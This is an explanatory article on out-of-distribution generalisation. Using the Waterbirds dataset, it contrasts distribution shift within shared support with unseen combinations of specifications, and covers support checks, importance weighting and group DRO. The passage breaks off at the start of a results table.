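# Out-of-distribution generalisation and extrapolation to novel specifications: what each assumes, when each works and where each fails

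## Two problems that share a name

Engineers train a machine-learning system by adjusting it until its outputs fit a set of examples, then use it on new cases. The textbook guarantees cover new cases that come from the same source as the training examples, but in practice new cases often come from elsewhere. Researchers call good performance on such cases *out-of-distribution generalisation*, a term that covers two problems with different remedies. In the first, the new cases are of the same kinds as the training cases but appear in other proportions or surroundings, as when a hospital buys a tumour detector trained on slides from other hospitals. In the second, a new case combines requirements that never occurred together in training, as when a designer asks an image generator for a scene that nobody has photographed.

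### One table, two cases

The Waterbirds dataset is enough to show the difference between the two problems. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the number of training images for each combination of bird type and background. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, also consider the dataset with one combination removed.

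| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | Case A: 56. Case B: none |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

In both cases the classifier has to recognise waterbirds on land. In case A all four cells have training images, though the cell for waterbirds on land has few, and in case B that cell is empty.

A rule that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images in case A correctly but get every waterbird on land wrong. On the test images, where half of each bird type appears on each background, the same rule would be right half the time. An engineer can address this in case A with the existing data by counting each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land about nineteen times, which gives the two backgrounds roughly equal weight for waterbirds. This isn't possible in case B because the training data contains no corresponding examples to reweight.

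The basic terms can all be applied to this table. The *distribution* of the data gives the probability of each kind of case, and a *distribution shift* is any difference between the training and test distributions. In what follows, *x* is the input, here the image, and *y* is the label, here the bird type. Under *covariate shift*, the frequency of inputs, p(x), changes, while the probability of each label for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. Under *label shift*, the frequency of labels, p(y), changes, while the distribution of images for each label, p(x|y), stays the same. Doubling both entries in the waterbird row of case A, to 2,114 and 112, would be a pure label shift, because waterbirds would become more common but 5% of them would still stand on land.

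The actual Waterbirds test set differs from the training set almost entirely in how bird types are associated with backgrounds, according to the counts in *Mind the GAP*. The share of waterbirds that stand on land rises from 5% in training to 50% at test time. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) also describes a change in the proportion of bird types, but waterbirds make up 23% of the training images and 22% of the test images. Whether this is covariate shift depends on what one takes as the input. If it is the whole image, p(y|x) stays the same, because the bird is as easy to identify as before. For a system that relies on the background alone, p(y|x) changes a lot, since 1.6% of land backgrounds in training have a waterbird, against 22% at test time.

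The *support* of a distribution is the set of cases to which it gives positive probability (or density), and *shared support* means that every case possible at test time was also possible in training. Case A meets this condition, but Case B does not if we read it as a distribution in which waterbirds never stand on land. Support is a property of the distribution, not the sample, so a combination missing from a dataset may be rare rather than impossible.

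An *environment* is a source of part of the training data, or a condition under which part of it was collected. Suppose two nature reserves each supplied a four-cell table, one with 95% of its waterbirds on water and the other with 80%. Each reserve would be an environment, and comparing the two would show that the background is an unreliable clue.

A *specification* is a requirement or attribute value that an input has or an output must satisfy, such as "waterbird". A *combination* assigns a value to every specification, and here corresponds to one cell. (Sagawa and colleagues call a cell a *group*.) The running example in *Structural Extrapolated Data Generation* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a picture of a peacock eating ice cream, with "peacock" and "eating ice cream" as the two specifications. *Marginal coverage* means that each single value occurs somewhere in training, even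 if only in other combinations. Case B has marginal coverage because its training data include waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. If the whole waterbird row were deleted, marginal coverage would be lost. Zhang and colleagues regard generation as impossible in that situation, because the data contain no information about the missing value in any setting. Mahajan and colleagues use the term *compositional shift* when test combinations are absent from training but marginal coverage holds.

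### Where the two traditions came from

The work behind case A goes back to methods for correcting unrepresentative samples. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, applied his method to the labour supply of women, whose wages a survey can record only if they have a job. He treated the resulting bias like the bias from a variable missing from the regression, and proposed a two-stage estimator to remove it. ("Specification" in his title means the choice of equation, a different sense from the one above.) *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives a simpler example. If a survey on the main square asks whether the city is overpopulated, the many respondents who live in the centre will push up the share who say yes. Giving less weight to their answers and more to those of people from the outskirts corrects the figure, provided the sample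 includes some people from the outskirts.

The covariate shift assumption made this kind of correction a general tool for prediction. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces the assumption to Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who in 2000 proposed multiplying the loss on each training example by p_test(x)/p_train(x). An input three times as common at test time as in training then counts three times as much. The ratio is undefined where p_train(x) is zero, as it is for the missing birds in case B. Covariate shift belongs to a wider family of problems called dataset shift, the subject of the MIT Press volume *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, to which Shimodaira later contributed.

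Reweighting relies on some knowledge of the target, which is unavailable in domain generalisation. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes the target distribution in domain generalisation as entirely unknown, with no inputs available from it, whereas in domain adaptation the engineer has unlabelled target inputs and assumes that they overlap with the training inputs. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) defines domain generalisation as training and testing on disjoint sets of domains, for instance animal photographs from some camera traps and then from others. It lists earlier datasets for tagging parts of speech, classifying land cover and analysing cells. It uses the term *subpopulation shift* when the test domains all occur in training but in different proportions, as in case A.

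Work on case B starts from language and thought. Noam Chomsky wrote of the "infinite use of finite means", and Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that mental abilities are systematic, so a person who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog". Machine learning researchers asked whether networks trained on some arrangements would handle the rest. In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to draw two simple shapes from a list of their positions, sizes and colours. In every training picture, at least one of the shapes kept its standard form. The network reproduced the training pictures almost perfectly but failed when both shapes varied, even though each variant had appeared in training.

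Zero-shot recognition applies the same idea to classifying objects. As *Not All Splits Are Equal* (2025) recounts, Lampert and colleagues showed that a classifier can name objects from classes absent from training if it has a list of each class's attributes. It can learn what "striped" looks like from zebras, bees and tigers, and then treat an unfamiliar animal as a new combination of familiar attributes. This works only to the extent that the attribute detectors also work on unfamiliar kinds of object, and *Not All Splits Are Equal* argues that existing datasets test this inadequately.

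Composable generation came last. Mahajan and colleagues trace it to work from 2020 onwards on *energy functions*, which assign a low number to an image that fits a specification and a high number to one that does not. With one energy, E₁, for the bird and another, E₂, for the background, the probability of an image is proportional to exp(−E₁ − E₂), so an image is likely only when it fits both. The formula does not require the two specifications to have appeared together, so a user can add energies for a pair that the training data lack, although the sum may not describe real images of that pair.

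### A line drawn in 2026, and where it blurs

In an appendix on related work from April 2026, Zhang and colleagues sort research on extrapolation by what researchers make assumptions about. In one category, researchers make assumptions about the data, "typically" that the training and target distributions have the same support. Zhang and colleagues put most out-of-distribution research here, and say it works by invariance (finding a relation between input and label that holds in every environment) or by reweighting. In the other category, researchers restrict the function that generates the data, for example to a linear or additive form, or to one with a separate slot for each object. Zhang and colleagues also mention work that assumes smooth shifts. They object that such assumptions are hard to verify from observed data. In their own proposal, they leave the functional form open and make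 assumptions about which features are relevant to which specifications. In 2023, Wiedemer and colleagues made a similar distinction between distributions that differ only in density and those that differ in support.

Zhang and colleagues qualify their claim with "typically", and it fits reweighting better than invariance. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, write that reweighting often assumes some overlap between training and target distributions, whereas invariance methods require none and typically rely on several environments instead. The reference that Zhang and colleagues give for this category is also weak support for a claim about generalisation, because it is a survey of out-of-distribution detection, the task of flagging unfamiliar inputs.

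Invariance methods can do without shared support in the raw inputs if they secure it in the features. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) presents an invariance method for graph data, with a proof that assumes support inclusion only for the features that reach the classifier. A waterbird on snow lies outside the support of the table, since no training picture has snow in it. If the system first reduces each picture to the bird alone, the classifier's input falls within the support of the training features.

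Other cases are harder to assign to one problem. *Change is Hard* (2023) includes under subpopulation shift cases where an attribute is missing from training altogether, so that even marginal coverage fails. Koh and colleagues observe that a test domain may be present in training at a very low frequency, and one of their satellite datasets deliberately mixes both problems by testing on familiar regions in later years. A 2022 study of nonlinear models by Dong and Ma has been classified both ways. Zhang and colleagues group it with work that predicts outside the support without addressing novel combinations, while Mahajan and colleagues count it among the proofs of compositional generalisation. The second classification fits the definitions used here better, since by Mahajan and colleagues' account, Dong and Ma assume a function that is additive over features and prove that it extends to unseen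 combinations of feature values.

A reader can therefore learn little from the label "out-of-distribution" alone. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses letter puzzles, and calls a test "compositional" if it puts familiar letters in a new order and "out of distribution" only if it includes a new letter, so case B would not count as out of distribution. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses "out-of-support" only when the training and test distributions have no cases in common. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the label does not determine which mechanism changed. For a system that learns by acting, this could be the starting state, the observations, the dynamics or the reward.

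### What stays fixed, and the cell with no data

Both traditions need something to carry over from training to use, and they choose much the same thing. Let P_g be the distribution of images in cell g, for a given bird and background. Sagawa and colleagues assume that every test distribution is a mixture of the same cells in new proportions q_g:

$$P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g q_g P_g$$

Koh and colleagues write domain shift in the same way, with domains in place of cells. Mahajan and colleagues make the corresponding assumption for case B, that the distribution of images given bird and background is the same in training and at test time. They extend it to cells that training lacks, provided each value occurs in training individually. Zhang and colleagues borrow from Heckman a selection variable, which records whether an example entered the dataset, and let it depend only on the specifications,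 so selection can leave a cell empty but cannot change the distribution of images within one.

The assumption can be false on either side. If the 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land all came from one zoo, and the classifier were then used on beaches, the distribution within the cell would have changed, and giving the zoo pictures more weight would not correct for the change.

The two traditions differ on what can be claimed about a cell with no data. In case A, the 56 images are direct evidence about their cell, and more photographs would add to it. In case B, nobody has sampled the fixed distribution. Two possible worlds could agree on the three filled cells and differ on the empty one. In the first, waterbirds on land look just as they do on water, apart from the background. In the second, they stand up and show legs that the water had hidden. Both worlds produce the same training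 data at any sample size, so no method can tell them apart from those data alone. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) contains a general result of this kind: for certain training distributions that leave part of the space uncovered, every learner fails on some target, however large the sample.

An assumption about how the parts combine has to replace the images available in case A. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) makes this replacement explicitly. It drops shared support, supposes that no test question ever occurs in training, and assumes instead that the knowledge of different experts fits into one shared representation, from which a model can join two facts that no single expert knew together. For the birds, the simplest such assumption is additivity, which means that a land background changes a picture of a waterbird in the same way as it changes a picture of a landbird. Additivity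 fails if there is an *interaction*, an effect of bird and background together that their separate effects do not account for. Waterbirds avoids one such interaction. Live ducks change posture when they leave the water, but Sagawa and colleagues pasted cut-out birds onto their backgrounds, so changing the background does not change a bird's posture.

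## Checking whether the target lies inside the training support

Before choosing a remedy, an engineer has to know whether the target resembles case A or case B. For discrete specifications, counting training examples is usually enough to tell. The engineer lists the specifications that matter, counts the training examples of every combination, and looks up each combination that will occur in use. For the birds, with snow as an extra background, the count has three possible outcomes.

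| Result of the count | Example | What the training data contain |
|---|---|---|
| Seen but rare | Waterbird on land, case A | 56 images of the combination itself |
| Unseen, but every value seen | Waterbird on land, case B | Waterbirds on water, landbirds on land |
| Contains a value never seen | Waterbird on snow | Waterbirds, but no snow |

Reweighting can help when a combination is rare in the training data, but the engineer must also check the effective sample size after weighting. If a combination never occurs but each of its values does, an assumption about how the values combine makes only some of the missing combinations recoverable. If a value never occurs, the engineer needs information from outside the training data, or has to accept a range of answers or an abstention.

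The result depends on which specifications are listed. If the bird camera will also run at night and time of day is added to the list, waterbirds on land occupy two cells, and all 56 images may be in the daytime one. But a very long list would leave most cells empty, because ten specifications with three values each make 59,049 cells, about twelve times the number of images in case A. The list should include everything that can change the label or how an input with that label looks, and leave out the rest.

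If the training examples are random draws, the sample size limits how common a missing combination is likely to be. A combination with probability *p* is missing from *n* draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. Case B has 4,739 images. If a random sample of that size contained no waterbirds on land, their true share could still be one in 1,600, and collecting more images might then turn some up. Collecting more images in the same way won't help if the process excludes the combination, for instance because the photographers only looked for waterbirds from a boat.

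Counting matching training examples does not work when a specification is a number. Suppose a robot has learned to push a block 10 cm and 12 cm, but has never pushed one 11 cm. A table with a separate row for each distance would put 11 cm outside the training support, even though it lies between two distances the robot has learned.

### A classifier that looks for missing overlap

For continuous inputs, a common check is to train a classifier to tell training inputs from target inputs. Where it is confident that an input comes from the target, training examples are scarce or absent. Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *FLUXtrapolation*, use this check in a benchmark on ecosystem fluxes, the exchange of carbon and water between land and air. Their data come from 207 measuring towers, with 13 input variables such as air temperature and vegetation type, and the eventual aim is to predict fluxes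 where no tower stands. The check has four steps:

1. Pool the training inputs and the target inputs, and mark each one with its origin. This requires no labels from the target.
2. Split both pools at random into halves and fit a classifier on one half of each. Its output, s(x), estimates the probability that input *x* comes from the target.
3. On the other halves, compute the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on training inputs and the accuracy on target inputs. A value near 50% means that the classifier is guessing, and 100% means complete separation. Fries and colleagues repeat this over ten random splits.
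4. Set aside target inputs with s(x) of 0.9 or more, and training inputs with s(x) of 0.1 or less, as lying outside the common support.

The cut-off corresponds to a ratio of densities. For a well-calibrated classifier,

$$\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)} = \frac{n_{\text{target}}\; p_{\text{target}}(x)}{n_{\text{train}}\; p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

where the *n*'s are the sizes of the two pools. If the pools are equal, a cut-off of 0.9 picks out inputs at least nine times as common in the target as in training. If there are four times as many training inputs, the same cut-off picks out only those at least 36 times as common, so the engineer should balance the pools or move the cut-off. A training density of exactly zero would require s(x) = 1, which no finite sample can establish. A confident region is therefore one where training examples are too scarce to be of much use, and they may or may not be impossible.

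The relation between input and label can change even when the test and training inputs overlap well. Fries and colleagues built three test sets: later years at towers already in training, 40 randomly chosen towers left out of training, and the 40 towers with the hottest climates. Balanced accuracy rose in that order, so the later years overlapped best with the training data. The researchers then reweighted the test inputs inside the common support to match the training inputs, and measured how much the prediction error still grew. They used this remaining growth to measure change in the relation. For water loss from soil and plants, it was marked for the later years and the hottest towers, but smaller for the random towers.

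The classifier can also pick up differences that don't matter for prediction. If every target photograph carried a new watermark, the classifier would separate the two pools perfectly, even if the birds and backgrounds were the same. Fries and colleagues list this kind of problem among the limits of their own check, because distances between observed inputs may not reflect the features that matter most for prediction.

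A classifier that is too simple makes the opposite mistake and misses a real difference between the training and target sets. Suppose the training set contains equal numbers of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and the target set contains equal numbers of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The sets share no combination of bird and background, but each type of bird and each background makes up half of both sets. A logistic regression that adds a score for the bird to a score for the background would give every image a probability of one half of belonging to the target set. To detect a missing combination, the classifier must be able to represent interactions, as boosted trees can.

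Detecting a shift also does not identify its cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded activity falls if people listen less. It also falls if a software fault fails to match some users to their listening events and fills the gaps with zeros, but those users are as active as before and no more likely to leave. Leest and colleagues simulated the fault by setting activity to zero in a random half of the records, and estimated the model's F1 score (an accuracy measure between 0 and 1) by reweighting older, labelled data. The estimate was off by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.09 when they assumed no change. When they simulated a real fall in listening, reweighting was off by only 0.01. An overlap classifier could flag either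 shift, so an engineer needs records from the data pipeline to tell which one has occurred.

### No label rule where there are no data

Fries and colleagues compare errors only within the common support, and there is a mathematical reason for this restriction. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that a change in the label rule has no definite size where the training distribution has no data. Write f_S(x) for the label that goes with input *x* in the training distribution (the "source") and f_T(x) for its label in the target. A standard measure of *concept shift*, meaning a change in p(y|x), averages the difference between the two over target inputs:

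$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{target}}\,\big|f_S(x) - f_T(x)\big|$$

For a waterbird on snow, f_T is "waterbird". The source has no pictures with snow, so it doesn't determine f_S there. An analyst could set f_S to either "waterbird" or "landbird" without changing the training distribution. If 30% of the target pictures have snow and the labels are coded 0 and 1, this choice can change the measure by up to 0.3. Error bounds that contain this term depend on the same arbitrary choice.

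Chen and Xia propose comparing each target input with nearby source inputs instead. They pair the two distributions by optimal transport, which chooses partners so that the average distance between them is small, and add a penalty that makes the pairing unique. Their measure, the average difference between partners' labels, has a single value even when the supports do not overlap. But it needs labelled examples from the target and is harder to interpret when partners are far apart. If the closest partner of a waterbird on snow is a landbird on pale sand, the measure registers a shift even though the labelling rule is the same. Their error bound, which uses this measure, also assumes that predictions and losses change at no more than a fixed rate as inputs move apart.

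### The answer changes with the space

In Chen and Xia's theory, *x* may be a raw input or a *representation*, the list of numbers a network converts an input into. An image can lie outside the training data in one space and inside it in another.

Much of the debate about whether a target lies inside the training support uses the *convex hull* of the training set, which is the set of all weighted averages of training examples, with non-negative weights that add to one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines interpolation as prediction inside the hull and extrapolation as prediction outside it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the same definition and argue that in more than 100 dimensions interpolation "almost surely never happens". They cite a theorem that, for points spread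 evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, a new point falls inside the hull as *d* grows only if the training set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. That is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions, and a small colour image from the CIFAR dataset has 3,072 dimensions.

Test images from the same source as the training images belong to the support by definition, even when they fall outside the hull of a finite training sample. The hull also contains points outside the support, such as the average of a photograph of a gull and a photograph of a forest, which no camera would produce. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor guide to performance, because current models do well on images that lie outside it.

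Researchers disagree about whether trained networks bring test images inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected some of the 512 numbers that a ResNet-18 network, pretrained on ImageNet photos, produces for each image. With 10 of the numbers, 90% of ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of the training images, but this fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) likewise reports that CIFAR-10 test images stay outside the hull in the 64-dimensional layer just before a trained network's output. By contrast, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compressed the last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a network that reduces data to a few numbers from which it can rebuild them, and found that most test samples lay inside the hull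 in the compressed space.

The number of dimensions probably explains much of the disagreement. In experiments by Balestriero and colleagues, a random projection to 10 dimensions put 81% of ImageNet test images inside the hull, and an untrained ResNet-18 put 91% there. Being inside the hull of a low-dimensional representation is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything useful. Bonnasse-Gahot also finds that hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion, even though most test samples meet it.

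A representation can also make a target look familiar by discarding what is new about it. If a network reduced each picture to its background, the missing waterbirds on land in case B would be grouped with the landbirds on land, and an overlap check would find no gap. Before checking support in a learned representation, an engineer should make sure that the specifications on the list can still be recovered from it, for example by training a small classifier to predict each one.

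### Seven hundred tests in materials science

The choice of space matters in practice to anyone who designs a test by rule of thumb. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. They used three databases of computed structures, with 76,000 to one million entries. For each task, they withheld one group of materials and trained on the rest. The group might be all materials containing magnesium, all those with an element from one row or column of the periodic table, or all crystals with a certain symmetry. They skipped groups with fewer than 200 members, which left more than 700 tasks. The models included random forests, boosted trees, a graph neural network called ALIGNN and a language model given text descriptions of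 crystals.

Li and colleagues tested models on kinds of material that were absent from training, but the models did well on most tasks. They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. When they withheld one element at a time from the Materials Project database, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements, and boosted trees did so for 68%. When they withheld one symmetry group at a time, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in every task. The worst results were for nonmetals, particularly hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

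To explain the pattern, they reduced each material's representation to two dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep close neighbours together. They then estimated the density of the training data at each test point and counted the point as inside the training region if the density was above 0.001.

| Withheld group | Share of test materials inside the training region |
|---|---|
| Contains magnesium | 76% |
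| Contains oxygen | 13% |
| Contains hydrogen | 13% |
| Contains an element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Has five or more elements | 92% |

The split between compounds inside and outside the region matched differences in accuracy within single tasks as well as between them. Among the oxygen compounds, R² was above 0.9 for those inside the region and close to zero for those outside. The 24% of magnesium compounds outside the region also had a much lower score than the rest.

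Li and colleagues report that earlier researchers had trained models on simpler materials and presented their success on materials with five or more elements as an emergent ability of large deep-learning models. Li and colleagues found that the error on these materials was lower than on an ordinary held-out sample, and that it fell steadily as the training set grew. They interpret this as interpolation.

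If elements are identified only by name, a withheld element is a value never seen in training. Several of the models avoid this problem because they describe atoms by shared properties, such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, which place a withheld element among chemically similar ones. With only about 1,200 structures, made of the six metals from chromium to copper, boosted trees predicted each withheld metal with an R² between 0.87 and 0.93. The language model, which treats each element symbol as a separate token, did worst in most of the single-element tasks.

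More training data had different effects inside and outside the region that the training data cover. For hydrogen compounds in the largest database, ALIGNN's error grew fivefold when Li and colleagues increased the training set from ten thousand to a million structures, all without hydrogen. An engineer with some labelled target examples can use this as a further check. If the error falls on ordinary test data but not on the target as the training set grows, the target probably lies outside the region.

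The density figures warrant caution. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight dimension-reduction methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Every corner lies outside the convex hull of the others, but the resulting plots wrongly suggested interpolation. UMAP was not among the eight, but it is also designed to preserve mainly local neighbourhoods. Li and colleagues acknowledge that density and error do not correlate perfectly, and their main text gives these percentages for only five of the 700 tasks. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they also changed the preprint's claim that models performed well on "most" tasks to "many". Still, if the UMAP plot were merely an artefact, the gap in accuracy between data inside and outside the training support would be hard to explain.

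### Unseen specifications for robots

The same distinction applies to a *policy*, the rule by which a robot or other agent chooses its actions. *Text-to-3D Policy* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains robot arms to follow written instructions that specify a target position, a distance to push or how far to open a door. No specification appears in both the training and test sets, but both sets come from the same families of tasks, so a new target position can lie very close to a training position. In five simulated families, with one demonstration for each training specification and the same test set throughout, average success rose from 32% with 10 training specifications to 50% with 20 and 76% with 40. We would expect this rise if the test specifications lay among the training ones and adding more training specifications narrowed the gaps, but the trend alone does not prove it.

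Whether a target lies inside the training support also depends on the representation, because the policy receives the instruction as a list of numbers from a language model rather than as a distance in centimetres. Yang and colleagues measured how well different representations preserve the geometry of the specifications, using a rank correlation with a maximum of 1. A generic language representation scored 0.37, and one they had aligned with recorded robot behaviour scored 0.72. In a poor representation, a position halfway between two training positions on the workbench may be far from halfway, so the policy can be extrapolating when the engineer thinks it is interpolating.

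In *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications*, Subramanian, Roy and Bansal (2026) define a family of tasks numbered from 0 to *L*, with start and goal regions that shift step by step. The training set always includes tasks 0 and *L*, so every unseen task lies between two trained ones. Their method learns a rule that turns the policy for one task into the policy for the next, and it solved about six times as large a share of unseen tasks as the earlier method it builds on. They motivate the approach with the idea that such a rule extends to arbitrarily many tasks, but testing this would require tasks beyond *L*.

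A task can lie within the training range and still be hard. In the same experiments, a policy that imitated the pooled training examples mastered the trained tasks but generalised poorly to the tasks between them. In one family, the best route passes through one waypoint for low-numbered tasks and another for high-numbered tasks, so a blend of the two neighbouring policies could miss both. Subramanian and colleagues handle this by splitting the task into simpler pieces and learning a rule for each.

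*SpecMAGIC* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) studies specifications that arrange familiar parts in new ways. The specifications are instructions for teams of agents, written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "visit A before B" or "never enter C". At test time, both the tasks of individual agents and the rules for coordinating them can differ from those in training. Such an instruction cannot be placed between two others on a numerical scale, and it belongs with case B in the count because only the arrangement of its parts is new. A planner breaks the instruction into subtasks, each with something to reach and something to avoid, and finds an order that satisfies all the requirements. Separate policies then carry out one subtask at a time.

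In this design, the planner handles the new combination of subtasks, and each low-level policy receives a familiar kind of subtask. A single network that took the whole instruction as input would receive a combination absent from its training data. Guo and colleagues prove that any plan the planner returns meets the specification and that, if a plan exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. The proof does not cover the plan's execution. An agent may begin a familiar subtask from a state in which it never began that subtask during training, so the engineer also has to check that each pair of subtask and starting state lies inside the training support.

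## Reweighting when every combination has been seen

The reweighting that corrects the proportions in case A is an instance of *importance weighting*. Let ℓ be the loss, which measures how wrong a classifier *f* is on one example, and let the *risk* be the average loss over a distribution. Three lines turn the target risk into an average over training data:

$$\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{target}}(f) &= \sum_{x,y} p_{\text{target}}(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y) && (1)\\
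&= \sum_{x,y} p_{\text{train}}(x,y)\,\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y) && (2)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[\,w(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y)\,\big], \qquad w = \frac{p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{train}}} && (3)
\end{aligned}$$

Only line 2 uses shared support. It multiplies and divides each term by p_train, which is only possible if p_train is above zero wherever p_target is. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) state this condition just before the same step in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*.

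The condition does not require the target to cover all of the training support. Suppose the bird camera will hang inland, where every background is land. The 1,241 training images with water backgrounds then get a weight of zero. The derivation still holds, so the only harm is the loss of data.

In case B, the target includes the empty cell, and reweighting fails because there are no training images in that cell to reweight. If the four groups are equally common in the target, the training data can represent only three quarters of it. A classifier could be right on every training image and still get 25% of the target wrong. The weights should average one over the training distribution. Here they average 0.75, which reveals the problem unless software rescales them to average one. *AIM* (2025) describes a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background match in every training image, so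 two of the four cells are empty.

The ratio is older than Shimodaira's 2000 proposal. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, cite sampling methods from the early 1950s. They also explain that the weights matter most when the model is too simple to fit all the data. For example, a straight line can't match a curve at every point, and the weights influence where the errors fall.

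### What the weights cost in data

*ExMap* (2024) confirms the four Waterbirds counts, which add up to 4,795. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) prints the same four numbers with the bird and background labels swapped. Because the distribution of images within a group stays fixed, it cancels from the ratio, and each group's weight is its share of the target divided by its share of the training set. For a target with four equal groups, the weights are as follows.

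| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.34 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 1.13 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 6.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 21.4 |

Large weights make an estimate noisy, because a few images then determine much of the result. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted images that would give an equally precise average, if the loss varies by the same amount in every group. For weights *wᵢ* it is

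$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{16}{\frac{1}{3498}+\frac{1}{184}+\frac{1}{56}+\frac{1}{1057}} \approx 652$$

The second form holds for four equally weighted groups. It gives the 4,795 images an effective sample size of about 652, which falls quickly as the smallest group shrinks.

| Waterbirds on land in training | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
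|---|---|---|
| 56 | 21.4 | 652 |
| 5 | 237 | 77 |
| 1 | 1,185 | 16 |
| 0 | undefined | undefined |

If there is only one such image, a quarter of the weighted loss depends on it. Case A can then become almost as hopeless as case B, even though every combination has been seen.

An engineer can use the same formula to work out which new data are worth collecting. Another 56 waterbirds on land would raise the effective sample size from 652 to 1,026, while another 3,498 landbirds on land would raise it to only 656. If collecting new data isn't possible, the engineer can cap the weights. A cap of 10 gives an effective sample size of about 1,138, but waterbirds on land then make up 13% of the weighted data instead of 25%, so the classifier is no longer fitted to the intended target.

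### Preparing for the worst mixture

Importance weighting needs a known target. An engineer who can't predict how often waterbirds will stand on land can prepare for the least favourable mixture instead. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) minimises the loss on the worst distribution in a chosen set. The set could contain everything within a certain distance of the training distribution, but Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann note that such methods become conservative when they have to allow for large changes. Sagawa and colleagues use *group DRO*, which restricts the set to mixtures of known groups. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so the aim is

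$$\min_f \; \max_g \; R_g(f)$$

where R_g is the average loss in group *g*. The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and alternates between two updates:

1. Multiply each group's weight by an exponential of its current loss, then rescale the weights to add to one: $q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\nu R_g} / \sum_h q_h\, e^{\nu R_h}$.
2. Adjust the classifier by one gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g R_g(f)$.

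Suppose the weights start at 25% each, the step size ν is 0.1, and the loss is 1.5 for waterbirds on land and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for the other groups. One update raises the weight of waterbirds on land to 27%. If the losses stayed the same, ten updates would raise it to 53%. In practice, the classifier improves on that group, so its loss falls and the weights settle. An earlier algorithm picked only the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found that the gradual update made training more stable. For convex losses, they prove that the gap between the worst-case loss and its lowest achievable value shrinks in proportion to 1/√T as the number of steps *T* grows.

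Group DRO needs a group label on every training example but none at test time. It can still help when those labels are imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where the task is to recognise blond hair and the misleading clue is gender. They replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes. *Worst-group accuracy*, the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst, fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still far above the 37.8% of ordinary training. But a group with no training images contributes no loss to the maximum that group DRO minimises, so the method ignores the empty cell in case B.

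Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with reweighting that gives each group equal weight, and with *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), ordinary training on the unweighted average loss. In their third dataset, MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the misleading clue. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set.

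| Worst-group test accuracy | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
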